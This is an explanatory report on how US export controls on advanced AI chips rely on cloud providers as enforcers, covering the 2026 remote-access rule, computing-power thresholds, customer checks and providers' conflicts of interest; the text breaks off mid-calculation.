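# Cloud providers as private enforcers of export controls, and their conflicts of interest

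## Why export controls came to depend on cloud providers

The United States restricts who may have the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and relies on private companies to enforce the restrictions. Some of these companies sell chips. Others are cloud providers, which own chips in data centers and rent out the computing power over the internet. The industry calls the largest American providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hyperscalers. The government expects cloud providers to identify their customers and refuse some of them, although providers earn money by serving customers.

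An export control is a law that requires government permission, usually a license, before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the controls on AI chips. Under its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, whether an export needs a license can depend on the item, destination, recipient or purpose. A seller can ship an ordinary laptop almost anywhere without a license, but may need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign companies and institutions it considers a risk. Some of the strictest controls apply to Country Group D:5, the export lawyers' term for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

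These duties continue after the first sale. A Malaysian firm that sends a controlled chip to another country, or sells it to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, may need its own US license. Washington also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that this applies even to chips that have never entered the United States.

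BIS imposed the first broad controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, and followed them a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An AI chip is not a weapon. It does the arithmetic needed to train an AI model and then to run it, and the government's worry is about what the resulting models could do. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency lists more effective weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. (The same document has "Super Intelligence" wherever one would expect "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order changed the official term.)

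In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS, Heim and Egan (2023) observed that a few powerful chips in one Chinese company's hands would add little to what China already has. The concern is that someone could combine many such shipments into one large system. The government's real aim is therefore to limit how much computing power a user can access, and users can access computing power without owning any chips.

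### Renting instead of buying

A company that buys chips has to provide a building, electricity and cooling for them, and can then use them as it likes. If it rents them instead, the chips stay in the provider's data center. The company sends its data and programs there over a network, the chips run the programs, and the results come back. This is called remote access, and the industry term for the service is infrastructure as a service.

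Heim and Egan noted that developers of the most advanced models were already turning to rented computing because large data centers cost so much to set up. But Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, point out that owning hardware can be cheaper and more predictable, and that owners are less exposed to policy changes. These trade-offs hardly matter to a company that cannot get a license to buy chips, because rented chips perform the same calculations.

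US export law treated the two transactions very differently, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. In October 2008 someone sent BIS five questions about cloud computing and grid computing, which spreads work across a loose group of scattered machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied on January 13 that providing computing capacity was a service and not subject to the export regulations, since the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS wrote that the provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If the provider also sent controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to the customer, that would be an export.

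The letter kept one restriction, which required an American provider to get a license if it knew that its service would directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

Another of the five answers, which has drawn less attention, concerned an existing control on remote access. At the time, nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use computers that an exporter had shipped under a particular license exception, either in person or over a network. BIS decided that this ban did not apply to a cloud in which a user's work might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. The inquirer had also told BIS that the provider could not see what application the customer was running. BIS accepted that description and imposed no duty on the providers, partly because it judged that they could not know enough to enforce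 the ban. The case for relying on providers today assumes that they can know enough.

BIS restated its position in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which was about software, not rented chips. Citing its earlier reasoning, BIS found no export of software when a foreign customer used a program on an American server without downloading it.

Neither letter had much bearing on national security until the chip controls took effect and made the gap obvious. Since November 17, 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered there, wherever the company itself operates (BIS, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needed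 a license to buy a rack of these chips, but it could rent an identical rack from a nearby data center, and the 2009 opinion implied that the rental was not an export.

Renting chips to Chinese customers through the cloud was not always lawful. Morgan Lewis reports that in May 2025 BIS warned foreign data centers with Chinese customers that training AI models for them could help military intelligence or weapons programs, and that supplying chips with knowledge of such a use required a license. Because this requirement depended on the purpose and on knowledge of it, ordinary commercial rentals remained legal. Tang and Tran describe the cloud as "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import chips, and cite reporting that actors with links to China used intermediaries to hide their identity and get access. This is evidence that people used the gap, but not of how much computing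 power they obtained through it.

### Attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration responded in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its combined limits on destination, quantity and end user. Morgan Lewis compares the rule to wartime rationing, with much larger rations for American hyperscalers and certain allies than for most of the world.

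The AI Diffusion Rule never had any practical effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS said in a press release that the rule burdened companies, offended countries placed in its second tier, and "stifled American innovation". In the meantime, BIS issued guidance on how companies could spot suspicious orders. The law firm saw this as a shift toward helping industry monitor itself, and policy then broadly moved in that direction.

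In January 2026 BIS began to consider licenses for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip somewhat less powerful than the best. One condition, published in the Federal Register, was that the final recipient must run "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. The company running these checks would often be Chinese, and Tang and Tran doubt that anyone could audit it credibly because the United States has such limited leverage inside China. Meanwhile the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to put cloud computing explicitly under export control law.

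BIS issued an interim final rule before the bill became law. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) argues that the rule considerably narrows the old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

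### Why American firms make attractive custodians

If chips are installed in Malaysia or Brazil, someone there has to decide who uses them. A company that holds controlled chips abroad and decides who uses them is a custodian, and US administrations evidently prefer American custodians. The Diffusion Rule favored US hyperscalers. The administration that threw out that rule later issued its own, in November 2026, which exempts companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent from a new license requirement for five countries, provided that the supplier files reports.

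Enforcing export controls through cloud providers is attractive partly because the provider keeps the chips. Heim and Egan, comparing chip sales with rented computing, argued that after a sale the government has no direct way to stop the buyer from passing the chips on, and that it cannot see how they are used or reverse its decision to allow the sale. A cloud provider can check a customer's identity repeatedly. It already measures how much computing each customer uses for billing, and it can cut a customer off the same day if something looks wrong or relations with the customer's country deteriorate.

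This comparison covers only what a provider could do, and a provider that is able to control how its services are used may not want to. Heim and Egan marked control over the end user and the end use as "possible", but control over the end user depended on a KYC scheme that they were asking the government to create.

American ownership also makes it easier for the United States to punish the company that holds the chips. The controls follow the chip, so US law applies to foreign data centers too, but the government may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in its reach. A hyperscaler has its executives, its bank accounts and most of its important contracts within reach of American courts, whereas a small operator in a third country may have none of these there. If that operator wants more chips, the government can threaten to cut off its supply, which is a serious threat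 but much less precise than a lawsuit.

Export controls also came to depend on cloud providers for commercial reasons, which are hard to separate from the security ones. Heim and Egan called American dominance in cloud computing a "useful chokepoint" and opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, because those customers would go to less regulated countries and the United States would lose visibility into their activity. That may well be right, but the argument for monitoring customers through American clouds is also an argument for keeping their business, which benefits the providers.

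Critics can object that a provider profits from customers it is supposed to refuse. A provider that turns away a large customer loses the rental income and may be left with expensive idle chips, while the whole country gets the national security benefit. Morgan Lewis, writing from the companies' perspective, calls data centers and their customers national security "first responders", but cautions that data centers "are not the police, nor are they even financial institutions", and that many of the judgments they have to make will turn out wrong.

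### Making a private company do the enforcing

This is called delegated enforcement, in which the state makes a private company detect, refuse or report other people's violations. The most familiar example is banks, which must look for money laundering among their own depositors. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) developed a theory of one form, gatekeeper liability, which he defined as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. An accountant who refuses to sign a client's false accounts is a gatekeeper, and so is a cloud provider that closes a violator's account.

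Kraakman did not think the device would work everywhere. It is likely to succeed when

- practicable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves fail to deter serious misconduct;
- gatekeepers have too little private incentive to intervene;
- gatekeepers can detect and stop violations reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business; and
- the law can induce gatekeepers to do this at reasonable cost.

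American fines seem to be a weak deterrent in chip rental, because a company in Shenzhen that rents through an intermediary and has no assets in the United States can mostly ignore them.

Cloud providers profit from the customers they are expected to police, but this conflict of interest does not by itself defeat the arrangement. Kraakman's scheme of gatekeeper liability does not require disinterested gatekeepers. Accountants are also paid by the clients whose books they examine, and there would be no reason to make gatekeepers liable if they refused wrongdoers voluntarily. The conflict does mean that regulators cannot rely much on providers' good intentions. Enforcement depends heavily on whether providers can catch violators and whether the law gives them enough reason to try.

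Cloud providers may fail to catch violators. Tang and Tran's working group discussed a customer who splits one large job across about ten clusters of chips, each too small to attract attention. To catch that customer, the threshold for scrutiny might have to be a tenth of the job size the government cares about. Customers whom American firms refuse may also turn to foreign providers or smuggled hardware.

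The burden on providers depends on how much they are asked to detect. Heim and Egan thought it would be low, because providers already hold billing records and could report twice a year how much computing each region was buying. Detecting a job that someone has deliberately scattered is harder. According to Tang and Tran, a provider would probably have to compare payment details, identities and the timing of activity across many accounts, most of which belong to researchers, startups and other lawful users. Some members of their group replied that a well-chosen threshold would affect only very large and expensive clusters, which is plausible for whole jobs but less so for scattered ones.

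Relying on cloud providers to enforce export controls can also reduce accountability. In *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of firms that regulators require to police other businesses, Van Loo considers the approach promising for agencies short of resources but warns that a badly designed version creates "unaccountable authority". An exporter can appeal if BIS refuses a license, but a customer refused by a cloud provider, rightly or wrongly, generally has no such procedure.

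## What the law asks providers to do

Most of a cloud provider's new obligations come from section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added in an interim final rule in November 2026. An interim final rule binds companies immediately, but this one is open to public comment until January 19, 2027, so details may change. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

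### The license requirement for data centers

Section 744.24 requires a license to move chips that will be used for certain rentals, though BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is itself an export. The requirement covers rentals that supply a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country (a "restricted company"). It also applies if an intermediary rents the chips and sublets them to a restricted company. BIS will decide license applications case by case.

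Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers. A transfer in export law is a change of user or use within a foreign country, so an American provider that buys chips in Texas and installs them in Virginia has neither exported nor transferred anything. It can apparently rent any number of those chips to a Beijing company without a license under section 744.24, even though the policy is meant to limit how much computing power restricted companies can reach. BIS writes that the control covers data centers "wherever located", but it also says the purpose is to control computing power in foreign data centers. Its 2009 opinion that renting is not an export still seems to hold for chips on American soil, and so does the old ban on knowingly assisting certain weapons work.

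The requirement depends on knowledge, which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. BIS can infer knowledge from evidence that a company ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. For example, if Nvidia sells 2,000 chips to an operator in Malaysia and has no reason to think that the operator has Chinese customers, section 744.24 does not require a license for the sale. But if the operator advertises its Chinese customers in its brochure, Nvidia can hardly claim not to know about them.

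BIS's general guidance has long allowed exporters to rely on what their customers say unless there is a red flag, meaning a warning sign that obliges them to ask further questions. The new rule seems to require more. BIS writes that data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the D:5 countries. "Robust" is a loose standard, and a provider that wants a customer's business has some reason to interpret it leniently.

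This due diligence covers more than the license requirement does. If Chinese investors own 40 percent of a Singapore startup, the provider has to look into the investment, but the investment alone does not trigger the license requirement, which depends on where the startup and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A company with no parent could therefore avoid the requirement by moving its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore, even if it kept the same founders and engineers. BIS might dispute that the move was genuine, but the provider would first have to notice the move.

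### How many chips reach the threshold

A volume of computing power counts as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power that US export rules use to set thresholds. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

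1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

It does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP comes out the same. (Nvidia often advertises double these speeds, by assuming that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation. The export rules do not count this shortcut.)

A customer reaches the 12,000,000 threshold with about 760 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,800 each. The number is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 are enough. Nvidia also sells racks of 72 chips that use a slightly faster version with a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 of those are enough. By either count, a customer crosses the threshold partway through its fifth rack.

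That is a lot of computing power for most businesses but not for a leading AI developer. If 760 H100s ran for a year at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, they would perform a little under 10^25 operations, the amount of training above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. The new threshold is also lower than the allowance in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which let sellers ship up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, to one recipient without a license, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The comparison is rough because that allowance counted chips shipped over a year, while the new threshold counts capacity that restricted companies can use.

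TPP measures speed, so it does not reflect how long a customer keeps the chips. On its face, the threshold covers a restricted company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend but not one that rents 700 for two years, even though the second could do about 300 times as much computing. A provider can check a limit on capacity fairly easily when it signs a contract. To apply a limit on total computing, it would have to meter each customer's use, though it already does much of that for billing.

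It is less clear whether separate customers count together. BIS refers in one place to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in another to "companies". If five unrelated Chinese firms each rent 200 H100s, none comes near 760, but together they have 1,000. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting on the threshold and on how capacity is added up.

BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot put 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings and treat them as separate. This rule could be a heavy burden for hyperscalers, whose data centers are closely networked. But it does not obviously cover a customer who rents 400 chips from each of two unrelated companies, neither of which would ordinarily know about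 the other contract. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. There are good compliance reasons to do this, but it could also help an operator stay just below the threshold.

### Changes of use and existing customers

If the license requirement applied only when chips were sold, cloud providers could mostly ignore it. The Malaysian operator could serve local customers for a year and then rent 800 H100s to a company in Shenzhen. Nvidia would have known nothing about this when it sold the chips, and the chips would not have moved since.

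Section 744.24 covers later changes of use. Once the operator starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold, BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to have a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale, so someone who buys an existing data center takes on the duty too. The operator at least has contracts with the final customers, while the chip's manufacturer may not know who they are.

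Buying servers made abroad does not exempt a company from the export rules either. The rules usually disregard a small share of controlled American parts in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot rely on this allowance when they know about a prohibited use.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. But they run on the same chips as other AI models, so a customer could rent 5,000 H100s to recommend videos and use some of them to train a language model. To apply the exemption, a provider needs to know what the customer's programs do, but BIS accepted in 2009 that a provider could not see this.

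Some data centers were already supplying restricted companies above the threshold before BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, by February 17, 2027. A provider that applies in good time could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow, because it needs to have the license by then. BIS warns that providers without a license will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that it would cut off their supply of new chips. Punishing them for the earlier rentals would be harder, since the law generally allowed those. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of these earlier arrangements, so a dispute over them seems likely.

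### The exemption for American companies

The same rule created another license requirement, based on destination. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that someone will divert them to restricted users. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. The requirement applies even if no Chinese customer is involved, so a Malaysian company that plans to rent its chips only to Malaysian hospitals still needs a license.

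The exemption for American companies, which depends on someone filing certain reports, covers only this five-country requirement, not section 744.24. Microsoft can therefore receive 10,000 chips at a data center in Malaysia without a license under the five-country requirement, but it needs one under section 744.24 if it knows it will supply restricted companies there with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

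Accounts differ on who files the reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the exempt American companies must file them every month. The law firm Morrison Foerster assigns the reporting to the exporter, reexporter or transferor, meaning the company that sends the chips. Its version is probably more exact, because export rules usually place such conditions on the shipper. Both accounts are right when an American provider ships servers to its own data center abroad. If Nvidia or a server manufacturer ships directly to that data center, Morrison Foerster's reading would require the company that ships to file.

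A company that sends chips can report how many it sent and who received them, but it may know nothing about the people who rent them six months later. Its reports could therefore help BIS find missing chips, but they are unlikely to reveal that a restricted company is renting too many chips.

The exemption also reduces the government's opportunity to review operators before they receive chips. BIS can examine a Malaysian operator's ownership, customers and plans, and attach conditions to its license. An American provider goes through this review only if it or its supplier concludes that section 744.24 applies. The government therefore relies on the provider's own judgment about its customers in countries that BIS considers unusually risky. A reasonable argument for this is that American courts can reach an American provider more easily than a foreign one. But a provider that looks less closely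 at its customers is less likely to find out that it needs a license.

### Duties from earlier rules and guidance

In May 2025 BIS published a list of red flags to help companies recognize attempts to divert advanced chips. They include a data center that cannot show it has enough power and cooling for the chips it is ordering, and a buyer that had never received such chips before the first controls in October 2022. The guidance does not create a new license requirement, but it affects what a company can later claim not to have known. A seller that ships to an empty warehouse after this warning will struggle to argue that it was unaware of a high probability of diversion.

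BIS's general guidance also tells companies to ask further questions when they find a red flag. If the answers don't resolve their concerns, they should drop the transaction or submit the facts to BIS, usually by applying for a license.

BIS issued further guidance on May 31, 2026, this time about parent companies. The license requirement for selling chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies dates from 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS answered that it had remained fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). The requirement covers companies that receive chips. A subsidiary that only rents them falls under section 744.24, which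 has a much higher threshold. A provider would need a license to sell one H100 to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, but generally not to rent 700 of them to the same subsidiary.

Chip sellers may later face a stricter ownership test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written a rule that would extend the restrictions on certain listed companies, such as those on the Entity List, to their affiliates, but has applied it only briefly. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends the rule until January 10, 2027. If BIS then lets the suspension lapse, sellers will have to find out whether a listed company has a large stake in the buyer, as well as where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

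Some duties fall on companies inside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires Chinese buyers of H200s to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on remote users. The rule replaced a presumption of denial for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips with case-by-case review. Under its conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the license applicant must give BIS a list of remote users.

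A Chinese data center with licensed H200s may rent them to many other Chinese companies, but it has to turn away any customer on the Entity List, even if that customer is an important national company or a military research institute. An independent laboratory has to test the chips before they leave the United States, but the buyer checks its own users.

### Proposals to identify customers and control remote access

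In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers. A provider would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and made sure that its foreign resellers did the same. It would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used its service to train a large AI model that could help with serious cyberattacks. The proposal covered all kinds of cloud services, including ordinary storage and web hosting, so providers would have had to pay to verify far more customers than the few who rent hundreds of AI chips.

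BIS does not appear to have finalized this proposal, and its legal basis has weakened. The identity checks were based on an executive order from January 2021, but the reporting requirement for AI training came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. A future rule could revive both parts, which would be especially useful for data centers in the United States, where section 744.24 seems to have little effect.

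The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that gives BIS most of its powers, so that BIS could control remote access to a chip as well as the chip's movement. BIS would no longer have to identify an export or a transfer to regulate a rental. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it will lapse unless the Senate also passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if it becomes law, providers would have few new duties until BIS wrote rules under it.

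### Whether a provider must report a suspicious customer

A cloud provider must investigate red flags and refuse certain business unless it has a license, but no rule now in force appears to create a general duty to report suspicious customers. If a customer's explanation is not credible, the provider can close the account without telling BIS. It can also report the customer voluntarily, and some providers may do so.

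The government does require reports from others in the chip supply chain, including companies that send chips under the American exemption. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) also describes new reporting requirements in a January 2025 rule on due diligence by the factories that make and package advanced chips. A cloud provider discloses its customers to BIS if it applies for a license to serve them. These applications will mostly reveal customers who are open about who they are, since a front company that has fooled the provider will not be listed as Chinese.

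Because providers have no duty to report refusals, a front company that one provider turns away can try another, which may not know about the first one's suspicions. BIS may not hear about either attempt. Refusals could be among the best evidence of how people are trying to get around the controls, but the government has no regular way to collect reports of them.

| Duty | Who bears it | What triggers it | What it requires |
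|---|---|---|---|
| Data center license, section 744.24 | The company sending the chips; the data center's owner or operator if the use changes later | Knowledge that restricted companies will get more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Checking; refusing without a license |
| License for existing services | Data centers that supplied restricted companies above the threshold before the rule | Continuing the service after February 17, 2027 | Checking; stopping without a license |
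| Five-country license | The company sending the chips | A shipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the American exemption applies | Checking; refusing without a license |
| Reports under the American exemption | The company sending the chips, according to Morrison Foerster | Use of the exemption | Reporting |
| Parent-company license (2023, confirmed in May 2026) | The company selling or sending the chips | A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | Checking; refusing without a license |
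| Red-flag guidance (May 2025) | Chip sellers and data centers | A warning sign of diversion or prohibited use | Checking; refusing if doubts remain and there is no license |
| H200 license conditions (January 2026) | The final recipient in China; the license applicant | A licensed sale of H200-class chips | Checking and refusing by the recipient; reporting of remote users by the applicant |
| Customer identification (proposed in 2024, not in force) | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | A foreign customer; training of certain large AI models | Checking; reporting |
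| Remote Access Security Act (not law) | Depends on later BIS rules | Remote access that BIS decides to control | Depends on later BIS rules |

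## What a provider can see, and when looking away pays

A provider needs a license under section 744.24 only if it knows that restricted companies will get more computing power than the threshold allows. So its duties depend on what it can find out about its customers and how hard it tries. Providers keep accurate records of how much computing each customer uses, but they usually know much less about who owns the customer. Finding out costs money and sometimes drives the customer away.

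### What a provider's records show

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues made an early inventory of the information providers hold. They drew on interviews with providers and on the privacy policies of companies including Amazon, Google and CoreWeave.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
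| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between computers in a cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some providers do | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| The customer's code and data | Usually not | Not applicable |

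Billing records are the most reliable information a provider has about a customer, because a customer can lie about its name but can hardly hide how many chips it uses. To bill correctly, the provider has to know, for example, that a customer reserved 800 H100s for 30 days. Multiplying chips by hours gives 576,000 chip-hours, from which the provider can estimate the most training the customer could have done.

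Providers can also guess fairly well what type of work a customer is running. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among the chips and little to the outside internet. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy using measurements such as power draw and temperature, without seeing code or data.

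Under section 744.24, the important facts are the amount of computing power and where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. It rarely matters whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. Providers can measure computing power very well, but they learn about headquarters mostly from the customer, and a restricted company has an obvious reason to lie.

### What the records leave out

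A cloud provider can see the name, address and bank account of the company that signs its contract. That company may belong to a holding company in a second country, which belongs to a parent in Shenzhen. The provider may be unable to trace this ownership, because some countries do not publish the names of shareholders. Even if it can, the structure alone proves little, since many lawful businesses have similar structures for tax reasons.

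Exporters can use specialized software to search corporate filings and other public records for links to restricted companies. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think these searches can uncover hidden owners, but they rate such customer checks only "medium" for effectiveness. They also note that a search before a sale cannot serve as continuous monitoring. This is a bigger problem for cloud providers than for chip sellers, because a rental can last for years. A customer that passes the check in January may have a Chinese parent by June, and may not tell the provider unless the contract requires it.

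Cloud providers could check their customers more thoroughly. Financial companies sometimes commission intelligence reports on the owners of their riskiest customers, and Heim and colleagues suggested that cloud providers could do the same, since few customers rent enough chips to train the most advanced models. A provider that does not know who owns one of its largest customers may not have paid to find out.

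Other checks cost very little. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends checking a new customer's ownership, line of business and date of incorporation, because a company founded just after the first chip controls may exist to get around them. It also recommends collecting signed statements about who will use the chips and for what. A customer that is hiding its parent company will probably sign a false statement too, but the statement could later help prosecutors show that it lied.

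Resellers make it harder for a provider to identify who uses its chips. If a provider rents 2,000 chips to a reseller, its records show how heavily the chips are used but not who the reseller's customers are. BIS treats it as a red flag when a cloud company buying chips cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. A provider can ask its resellers for the same assurance, but it must then trust the checks of a company that, like the provider itself, earns money from the customers it is supposed to refuse.

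Providers also know little about what their customers' programs are for. They generally design their systems so that they cannot inspect customers' code and data, and many businesses would not use a cloud service otherwise. Confidential computing, which some chips support, hides still more from the provider by keeping data encrypted even while the chip processes it. But Heim and colleagues hoped that, with further development, it could let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest.

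This limitation matters most for rules that depend on purpose, like the one BIS (2025) applied to AI models for military intelligence or weapons programs. A provider can see that 5,000 chips are training something, but it cannot tell from power readings whether the finished model will recommend videos or plan military logistics.

Each provider sees only its own part of a customer's activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that classifying work becomes less accurate when a customer spreads its training across several providers. Heim and Egan proposed that providers share information about customers approaching a threshold. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. It would work best on customers who use the same identity with every provider, which customers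 with something to hide are the least likely to do.

### When ignorance counts as knowledge

BIS can treat the deliberate avoidance of facts, which lawyers call willful blindness, as knowledge. Otherwise, a manager who strongly suspected a violation could escape liability by choosing not to check.

Suppose an engineer at a cloud provider notices that a Singapore customer's technical questions keep coming from email addresses at a company in Shenzhen. She tells her manager, who asks her to stop looking into it. The provider has not confirmed who owns the customer, but BIS could treat it as if it knew. If the customer's papers had looked normal and nobody at the provider had seen anything suspicious, the provider might have been careless, but that would not count as knowledge.

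In *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its general guidance on knowing one's customer, BIS tells companies "Do not self-blind". It gives the example of a company that has its sales staff ask customers not to discuss how they will really use a product. A policy of avoiding bad news gives a company no protection, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a heavier penalty. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, so the provider in the Singapore example could be liable for what the engineer noticed even if she had told nobody.

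When there are no red flags, the guidance does not generally require a company to seek out information it would not normally receive. A provider that has never asked for a customer's ultimate parent company on its order form will therefore receive fewer answers that raise red flags than one that asks.

BIS has since made it harder for a provider that never asks about its customers' parent companies to claim that the omission is innocent. Its May 2025 guidance lists as a red flag a seller's inability to determine where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and the November 2026 rule calls for "robust due diligence". It is less clear how much more a provider has to check if the customer gives a plausible answer.

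The May 2025 guidance also calls for additional scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the 760 chips that reach the section 744.24 threshold need only about 1 megawatt. A company that used the older 10-megawatt figure to decide which data centers to examine closely would miss many that are large enough to need a license.

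In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of knowledge. This would have made a company responsible for what a reasonable company in its position would have realized, whatever its own managers suspected. The current definition keeps the older wording. The difference matters for cloud providers because it is easier to show that a company should have asked a question than that it deliberately avoided the answer.

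Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* explains that most export controls carry strict liability, so a company can violate them without knowing or intending it, although knowledge tends to increase the penalty. Strict liability helps the government less with section 744.24, because a provider that is truly ignorant has not broken that rule.

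An investigator therefore has to show what the provider knew or avoided learning. If the provider ran a full ownership check, found a parent in Shenzhen and kept the customer, its records prove the case. If it never ran a check, the government would need emails, instructions or witnesses to show whether the provider was willfully blind or its sales office was just busy. If the government rarely brings these harder cases, companies will learn that it is safer not to check.

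Access records create a similar problem. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises data centers and cloud providers to consider logging who used their systems, when and from where, because an investigation may depend on that information. A provider that trusts its customers has good reason to follow this advice, but one that has doubts about a profitable customer may prefer to keep fewer logs.

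### When a check pays

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty has to be before checking is profitable. Suppose that a provider without a license is about to sign a contract for more computing power than the threshold allows. It can first check whether the customer is a restricted company, or a front for one. Let

- m be the profit from the customer;
- q be the chance that the customer is restricted;
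- c be the cost of the check;
- p be the chance that the government later catches a violation; and
- F be the penalty if it does.

Assume for now that the check is always right, that the provider drops any customer it finds to be restricted, and that the provider is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average profit.

A provider that checks always pays c, and it keeps the customer with probability 1 − q. Its expected profit is

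(1 − q)m − c.

A provider that does not check always earns m. With probability q the customer is restricted, and the government then catches the violation with probability p. The expected profit is

m − qpF.

Checking is more profitable when (1 − q)m − c is greater than m − qpF. Subtracting m from both expressions and rearranging gives qpF > qm + c, and dividing by q gives

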